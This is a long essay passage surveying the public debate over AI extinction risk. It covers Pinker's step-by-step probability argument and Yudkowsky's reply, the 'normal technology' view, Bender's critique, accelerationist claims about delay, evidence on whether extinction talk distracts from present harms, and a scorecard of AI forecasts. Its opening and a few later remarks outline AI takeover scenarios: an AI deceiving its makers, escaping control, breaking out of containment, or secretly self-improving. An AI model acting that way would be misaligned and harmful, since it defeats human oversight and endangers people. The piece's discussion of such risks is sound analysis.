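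Pinker's main argument is that extinction requires a long series of events. Somebody must build an AI with superhuman powers of invention. The AI must adopt the goal of killing everyone, hide this from its makers and escape their control. It must acquire the physical means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines. It must also defeat armies, health services and other AI systems, and carry out the whole plan without a serious mistake. Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calculates that six such steps would each need a probability of about 82% to give even a 30% chance of extinction. If each had a probability of 50%, the result would be under 2%.

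Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". The steps depend on one another, so people go wrong when they estimate the probability of each step without taking the earlier ones into account. An AI that had already deceived its makers and escaped would be a formidable opponent, much more likely than a randomly chosen AI to defeat the remaining resistance. Pinker's second step is also too narrow. Many safety advocates expect an AI to pursue some other goal and kill people as a side effect, much as builders kill ants, and some of the catastrophes they fear would not require killing everyone.

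People who take AI risk seriously also multiply the probabilities of separate steps. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, assigned probabilities of 40% to 95% to six steps toward a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Their product was about 5%, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Pinker's arithmetic is a good reason to doubt an estimate of 30%, but a careful person can do similar arithmetic and still be alarmed.

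Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that Hollis Robbins wrote in Rand's voice. Rand complains that both men think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. (Alexander does want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fails.) "Denier" is a poor description of someone with Pinker's views, and using it would be a substitute for answering his argument. Alexander's "dishonorable" is different because it refers to how Pinker has treated opponents, and Alexander answers his arguments before he gets to the insults.

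### A technology like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They separate three steps that forecasts often treat as one: inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. Invention can be quick, but adoption depends on how fast people, companies and laws change. They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades, and they expect much of people's work to shift toward controlling AI.

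They recommend resilience, which means strengthening society so that it can withstand many kinds of accident and attack. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, because this would concentrate power and fail badly if the technology leaked. They also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation. A request for a persuasive email, for example, looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster.

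Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answered in July 2025 that people were already adopting AI much faster than earlier technologies, sometimes without their employers' permission. Their stronger argument was that the most dangerous development doesn't require adoption. If a company uses AI to improve AI, the whole process can happen inside that company while hospitals and law firms are still deciding whether to use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence about electricity doesn't cover this process, because electricity couldn't design better generators, so they still have to show that something would slow it down.

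In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter, formerly *AI Snake Oil*, after the essay. In November they published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI companies should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for a secret attempt at rapid self-improvement. They still disagreed about how soon strong AGI might come. "Denier" is a poor description of people who agree with the *AI 2027* team on this much and who propose safeguards.

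### A machine that understands nothing

Bender and Hanna reject more of the safety advocates' premises. In *The AI Con* they describe AI as "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". They consider "artificial intelligence" a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of automation, and Bender calls chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". In their view, those who promise paradise and those who predict extinction both encourage the public to mistake a product for a mind. They want people to ask who benefits from a system, who did the labor behind it, and whether anyone needs it, and they recommend resisting the hype with ridicule.

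Bender's reasons go back to a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller, a fellow linguist, published in 2020. Two people on separate islands exchange messages by undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never seen a stick or a bear. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning.

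Chatbots can now answer the question about the bear, though Bender could reply that they repeat what people who know about bears have written. For safety, it may not matter who is right. Alexander argues that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his case "requires nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this". He responds well to the argument about meaning but doesn't answer Bender and Hanna's questions about labor and power.

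"Denier" fits Bender and Hanna better than it fits Pinker, since they do reject the idea that these systems are intelligent. But it leaves out their reasons and suggests that they are complacent about AI, when they accuse the industry of serious harm. "Shill" makes no sense for them, because they tell their readers not to buy the product. Their own word, "con", has a similar weakness. It implies that the salesman knows his claims are false, so it is no rebuttal to people such as Jacob Coxon, who appear to believe what they say.

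### The cost of delay

Accelerationists argue that caution also kills people. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder", a harsher label than any that safety advocates use for him.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. Each year of delay in developing it would then mean six million more deaths. Gowers notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million expected lives. On these figures, a year's delay would save more lives in expectation than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.07 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% could easily believe that a year of safety research would achieve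 this, but someone who thinks it is one in a million could not, because the entire risk would be smaller than the required reduction.

Andreessen's best answer would be that a delay might not reduce the risk, for example if a less careful country used the time to take the lead. Others who oppose regulation argue that progress will slow on its own. *From the New World*, a newsletter that replied to *AI 2027*, says that fundamental AI research is getting harder and that earlier technologies, from antibiotics to railroads, also slowed as they matured. But this argument weakens Andreessen's, because the slower AI improves, the fewer lives would be lost to a year's delay. The newsletter also cites an estimate that complying with a single reporting rule could take a business up to 1,140 hours, or about seven months of one person's work.

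Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency donor, replied to the manifesto in November 2023. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually does great harm. But he considered AI "fundamentally different", because people can recover from most inventions that go wrong but not from extinction. He proposed speeding up technologies that mainly help people defend themselves, such as vaccines and secure software. His reply is the best because it accepts that delay does harm and asks which technologies are worth the risk.

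"Accelerationist" accurately describes Andreessen's argument, but "shill" doesn't, because his firm's investments don't affect whether a delay in AI development would save more people than it killed.

### Where the arguments part

The labels suggest that the other side refuses to face facts or has the wrong values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tested a similar idea in *Why They Disagree*, using the first 493 episodes (April 2018 to March 2026) of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. The study was first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026.

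Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, broke down what each guest said about AI into premises and conclusions, and a third, GPT-4.1, combined their work. The models sorted the premises into five kinds: facts about the present, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with an optimistic argument and a pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of these pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about AI and human relationships.

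The models searched each contradictory pair for root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. The two columns below would match if people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise.

| Kind of premise | Share of premises in the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
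| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | About 5% | About 4% |

Two-thirds of the root disagreements are about causes and forecasts. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures and use good AI systems to block bad ones, as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that nobody can guarantee the safety of a system that keeps rewriting itself, and that people would get no second chance after a failure. Across the podcast, pessimists mostly described a loss of control. Optimists replied that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that animals evolved.

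If this is right, "denier" is the wrong word for most of these skeptics, because they disagree with safety advocates mainly about what will happen next. But the evidence comes from one podcast, whose guests tend to argue about science and technology, and a show with more labor organizers might have turned up more conflicts over values. About three-quarters of the conclusions also depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated, which the models supplied by assuming the speaker was being coherent. Two people checked 200 of the arguments and had no reservations about 196.

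Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why anyone holds a view, so the study can't show that a particular guest is honest. A paid spokesman could give the same reasons as a sincere skeptic, and a listener would still have to answer them. Koçak and colleagues also worry that a dispute about forecasts could turn into one about identity, which evidence is much less likely to settle. Even now, evidence and discussion may not be enough to settle the dispute. An earlier project, which also traced the disagreement to causes and forecasts, brought opposing experts together for months, but they hardly moved toward each other.

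## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

People who disagree about whether AI could cause extinction also disagree about whether repeatedly raising the subject does harm. In June 2023, shortly after the heads of several leading laboratories signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand. Timnit Gebru and many other AI ethics researchers have made the same complaint.

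The worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", which doesn't make it the greatest risk.

### Four claims in one

Calling something a distraction implies that it takes attention from other things and doesn't deserve it. In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, disputes the second part. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI, he suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in ten million flights. Nature's editors could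 not have been nearly that sure that AI won't cause extinction. Price gives a good reason to pay extinction some attention, but he doesn't establish how much, or whether present harms lose out as a result.

Critics who say that present harms do lose out may mean any of four things:

- Members of the public who hear about extinction worry less about biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.
- Journalists cover extinction in place of those harms.
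- Legislators write rules for future systems and neglect the ones in use.
- Donors and researchers put money and careers into preventing extinction that would otherwise have gone into present harms.

Each claim compares the world with one in which people talked less about extinction, and nobody can observe that world. Attention to present harms could have grown since 2022 and still be lower than it would have been with less talk of extinction.

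### The argument and its weak links

Critics have mostly made the argument in interviews and opinion pieces. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of extinction has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, it lets companies steer discussion toward future risks, and it leads politicians to focus their proposals on future AI.
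2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm AI does today.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does, since it excited investors and alarmed safety advocates at the same time. AI executives are also prominent in policy debates, but their money and power are enough to explain that. Executives have long dominated such debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down.

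The evidence about what companies choose to discuss is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues note that in February 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. That shows only that Google reacted to a scandal it could not ignore. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about risks, but a company could do that and still prefer to talk about the far future in public.

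The second premise assumes that attention is limited and that AI's dangers compete for it. Swoboda and colleagues reply that interest in one danger can increase interest in others. They concede that some choices conflict. For example, someone worried about discrimination might want developers to remove biased material from their training data, while someone worried about extinction might think this would achieve nothing.

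These are good objections to the argument as a whole, but a critic doesn't need to show all four effects. Even if talk of extinction only helped executives dominate the debate, that could crowd out other subjects. A lack of evidence for an effect also isn't evidence against it. And one of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

### Five headlines and 10,800 people

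Political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested whether talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one.

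In each experiment, one group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, along with the opening lines of each story. Another group read about present harms, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ between groups only in subject.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and present harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

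| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
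| The same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If anything, they also made people think it was more capable of causing present harms.

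One result favors the critics. In May, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment. But half of the May participants were British and none of the June participants were, so the June result can't rule out an effect in Britain. It also can't rule out a small drop among Americans, since the reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way.

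Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if they took extinction literally. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes says that talk of distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to the problems AI causes today, which is a more careful conclusion than the one in the paper's title.

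### What five headlines can't show

By February 2024, participants had lived through a year of headlines about AI and extinction. If that coverage had already reduced their concern about present harms, it would have done so in the control group too, and comparing the groups would not reveal it. The questions also reminded everyone of present harms, whereas someone reading the news sees only what an editor has chosen. And a questionnaire lets people rate every danger highly, even though they don't have enough time or votes to act on all of them.

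Longer exposure would be a better test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people before and after an entire book talk at Harvard in March 2026, but it reports changes in their views on existential risk, not on present harms.

Evidence from outside the laboratory covers a longer period but is weaker on causes. An analysis of Google searches, cited by Swoboda and colleagues, found that searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright all rose after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023. In a further test meant to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally, interest in extinction was associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

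*Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study for the media-monitoring firm CARMA, surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries. When asked which risks of AI were serious, 51% chose cybercrime, 46% misinformation, 45% job losses and 40% AI that operates beyond meaningful human oversight. Bias and discrimination came last, at 20%. That is discouraging for researchers who have spent years on biased AI, but most of the risks that ranked higher are also present ones. The American protests of 2026, which included complaints about data centres and jobs, also suggest that talk of extinction has not distracted the public from present harms.

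Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who considers AI a normal technology, used to make the distraction argument. When the Zurich paper appeared, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished individuals' opinions, which the experiments measured, from campaigners' influence on policy. He thought the argument had failed on policy too, because the two camps' campaigns had often helped each other.

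### What journalists covered

Extinction has never taken up much of the news about AI's dangers. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 that reported a harm or risk, and an article could count in more than one category.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
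|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Journalists wrote about lost jobs and discrimination far more often than about extinction, but they wrote about extinction almost four times as often as about environmental damage. Right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and about the environment less often (0.7% against 2.4%). These figures are approximate, because a language model sorted the articles and made a fair number of mistakes, and because the sample left out paywalled articles. They also cover the whole period at once, so we can't tell from them whether coverage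 of extinction displaced other stories for a few months in 2023.

The AI Incident Database collects media reports of harm involving AI. According to Booth (2026) in Time, its count rose 50% year on year between 2022 and 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. More people were using AI, so more went wrong, but reporters evidently kept writing about it. Present harms also compete with one another for coverage. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted such reports into 14 themes and found that some had gained a larger share of coverage while the share of others had fallen.

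Sanchis analysed 6,006 articles and found that loss of human oversight was the leading risk in coverage of AI in 2025, but that cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in the first half of 2026. The articles predate Jacob Coxon's resignation, which may have temporarily reversed the change.

Some scholars object that the warnings distract rich countries from present harms in poor ones. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes the charge that wealthy people in the global North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". African news outlets don't seem to have adopted those priorities. Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk got less coverage in Africa than in any other region, and societal risks got more. The complaint fits international negotiations better than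 news coverage, since rich countries have more say over the agenda in negotiations.

### What legislators did

The best evidence that talk of extinction displaced other subjects comes from the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and only one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to those problems. More than 100 civil society groups and unions signed a letter calling the event a missed opportunity.

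In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute continued to cover present harms such as fraud and child abuse, along with weapons and cyberattacks, but it dropped bias, the harm that many AI ethics researchers care about most.

American politicians continued to act on present harms after talk of extinction spread. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which followed the busiest months of that talk, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. In 2025 he signed the milder SB 53 and, two weeks later, a law requiring the makers of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. Congress has passed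 little AI legislation of any kind, but its main success, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes.

In the United States, the main obstacle to laws on present harms has been opposition to regulating AI at all, and the people who oppose regulation usually oppose laws about catastrophe too. Defenders of the distraction argument could still be right that legislators would have done even more about present harms without the warnings about extinction.

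### Money and careers

Donors now spend far more on preventing catastrophe than on bias or privacy. In 2025 alone, Coefficient Giving granted roughly twice as much for AI safety as ten foundations promised in 2023 for work on present harms, and the foundations set no timetable.

The gap doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Coefficient's founders came to AI through effective altruism, and if they had never heard of existential risk, they would more likely have spent the money on malaria or pandemics than on biased hiring software. Groups that work on present harms also kept receiving grants. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. These are only two recipients, and a change in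 donors' priorities could take more than a few months to show up in their grants.

Careers are harder to divide between the two fields than money, because a young researcher who works on controlling superintelligence can't spend the same hours on facial recognition. Nobody has counted how many of these researchers would otherwise have worked on present harms. A large shift seems unlikely, since only 3% of AI researchers in a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry.

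Companies probably influence what researchers study more than either group of donors does. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that too many AI publications come from company laboratories or from academics who depend heavily on industry money. Such influence would hold back research on present harms even if nobody mentioned extinction.

### Questions nobody asks the executives

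The complaint is strongest when it is about who gets to speak. An executive invited by a government or broadcaster to discuss the fate of humanity may never have to answer for harm the company's products have recently done. On the second evening of the British summit, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, interviewed Elon Musk on stage in London, and Musk predicted a time when nobody would need a job. Reporters in the audience could not ask questions. American regulators were then investigating crashes involving Autopilot, the driver-assistance software made by Musk's car company, Tesla.

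This version doesn't require the public to become less worried about anything, so the Zurich experiments don't bear on it. Some evidence also supports it. Sanchis found that chief executives made up 30% of the commentators in AI coverage in the first half of 2026, and other senior executives another 25%. Academics made up 14%, campaign groups and think tanks 3%, and unions 1%. The study's own summary puts chief executives at almost half, so their exact share is uncertain. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published in the year to June 2022. The newspapers were generally cautious and wrote more about current uses than about speculative futures, but their articles were more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own products.

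Executives still face some scrutiny over present harms. Senators asked Sam Altman about jobs, elections and musicians' copyright at the same 2023 hearing where he proposed a licensing agency. In Sanchis's sample, 11% of the coverage of chief executives and AI also concerned layoffs, and just over half of those articles were negative.

Promising to cure cancer lets an executive avoid awkward questions just as well as talking about extinction does. Interviewers could solve most of the problem by asking about what the company has done recently as well as about the future. Safety advocates have no reason to object, since a company that hides its current failures is unlikely to be frank about later ones.

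### One law for both

Many people in both camps reply that they want the same rules anyway. Price argues that responsible regulation has to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and that concentrating on either alone would weaken it.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for AI that sorts job applicants or decides who gets credit. It also requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Act defines serious incidents to include deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A regulator could therefore learn about discrimination by a model and a model's attack on a power grid through the same reporting requirement.

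But a shared law doesn't remove every conflict. In 2025 the EU published a code of practice that explains how the makers of these models can comply. Early drafts listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The final list drops discrimination but keeps loss of control, alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Companies must still consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, when they look for other dangers, and the Act's rules on hiring and credit still apply. Fear of extinction may not be why discrimination came off the list, since companies had also lobbied for a lighter code.

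## Whose predictions have held up?

How much attention extinction deserves depends partly on whether its forecasters can be trusted, and each side says the other keeps getting things wrong. In August 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's AI adviser, said the "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. In September 2026 the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, accused the skeptics of a "neverending shell game". He recalled that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved famous mathematical problems. Both have now happened. He complained that people who used to call these things impossible now deny having said so and name a new test.

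### Misses on every side

Gary Marcus publicly grades his own predictions. His *Review of past predictions* included 25 for 2025, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted as correct sixteen of the seventeen he had been most confident about. Some of these were very safe, such as the predictions that copyright lawsuits would continue and that AI would replace less than a tenth of the workforce within the year. He did worse on the valuations of major AI companies, which he thought might start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October. He then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", but he allowed for a further rise before the fall, which makes the prediction hard to refute.

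Company leaders have mostly promised too much too soon. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, offered to bet against it, and would have won. By mid-2026 Musk was predicting the end of 2026, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026). Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said early in 2025 that AI agents would soon unleash a "digital labor revolution". Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, describes one such agent spending 14 minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 6% in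 Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Some failed predictions look less foolish now. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one by Aidan McLau, an AI engineer, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, during 2025. None did, but AI helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. McLau had the date wrong, but his miss didn't show that the idea was absurd.

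In 2022 Marcus listed five things that he predicted AI would be unable to do in 2029, and he agreed to lose a bet if it managed three of them. Other people added to the stake, which reached $500,000 (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). One item was converting arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check (The Next Web, 2022). In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had done this in 24 days for a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Marcus could object that converting one proof doesn't show that AI can convert arbitrary ones, but AI has three more years to improve.

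Even forecasts written to be checkable within a year are often wrong. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, has graded 69 of its own predictions as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The table lists predictions from all four camps, with exact wording in quotation marks.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (safety advocates), April 2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | Mid-2025 | Wrong: the best score was 74.5% |
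| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | The leading company's revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | Right: OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The *AI 2027* team, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher "will likely arrive at some point in 2027" | End of 2027 | Open |
| Geoffrey Hinton (then at Google), 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists within five years, so "people should stop training radiologists now" | 2021 | Wrong: hospitals still need them |
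| Musk (company leader), April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Dario Amodei (company leader), March 2025 | "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of" code | September 2025 | Wrong for the industry as a whole, though AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" emerges in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
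| Marcus (hype critic), June 2022 | AI "will not be able to take arbitrary proofs" and make them checkable by computer | 2029 | Probably wrong already |
| Marcus, January 2025 | "We will not see artificial general intelligence this year" | End of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, late 2025 | "In the midterms, AI will be an election issue" | November 2026 | Right |
| Marcus, late 2025 | "AGI is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term" | January 2029 | Open |
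| Sriram Krishnan (accelerationist), 2025 | Imminent AGI is "now effectively proven wrong" | None | Premature |
| Sacks (accelerationist), August 2025 | "Apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself" | None | Few job losses so far; AGI unsettled |

The two accelerationists gave no dates, so no particular day can prove them wrong.

### A scenario with a year in its title

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. In their story, a company automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence in 2027. In one ending people slow AI development in time, and in the other the AI destroys humanity.

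The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year a little less can still expect AGI to arrive after 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander told readers to think of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team considered plausible. Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 while they were writing, and they kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change".

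In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Programming scores were lower than predicted and OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted, but revenue was slightly higher. They were grading their own predictions, but they published the predictions and results for others to check.

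In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than the AI 2027 scenario and gave his new estimate as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, presented this as proof that Washington had built its policy around a fantasy. Vice-President JD Vance had mentioned the scenario. Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, also noticed the change and, in Marcus's words, was "frankly pissed that he was sold a bill of goods".

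The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". AI Futures Project objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that such articles compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the delay look longer than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years, from 2028 to 2030. The objection is correct, but the team should have expected readers to take the year in the title *AI 2027* for its forecast.

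### The mood of late 2025

Officials had other reasons to think the alarm was over. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which Sam Altman had said felt "like a PhD-level expert" on every topic. Bugs spoiled the launch, and many users found the new model worse than the old ones in daily use. Sacks argued that several companies' models had similar abilities, so none was advancing far ahead of the others toward superintelligence. He added that cheap open models were spreading power, that start-ups would build specialized products on top of the big models, and that people still had to prompt the models and check their work. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives.

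The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety to find out whether any of this had changed their minds. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that most had moved their expected dates back slightly and were relieved. "Thank God we have more time", said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Kokotajlo was angrier, and called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought even the possibility of AGI within 30 years would be a huge matter. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for worry "isn't about imminence".

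Russell is right about the basic argument, since a machine that nobody can control is dangerous whenever it arrives. But the case for a pause now depends much more on dates, and some of the most prominent warnings since then have included them. Jacob Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger wrote of the next ten years.

The officials' evidence was also thin. A disappointing product in 2025 could not disprove a forecast about 2027 or 2030, and measured progress was speeding up at the time. The testing group METR tracks the length of programming tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person would need. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated that this length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024. He concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had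 involved no very large jump.

### What AI did in 2026

By spring, forecasters were finding that they had been too cautious about AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions from mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of programming tasks AI could complete already seemed too low. A few months later, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also appeared wrong, although the author found that result more ambiguous on inspection.

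The most dramatic results then came in mathematics. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open for 167 years, and two nearly simultaneous proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty all appeared within ten days in November. A 16-year-old student working on her laptop with her own AI system produced some of the lesser results.

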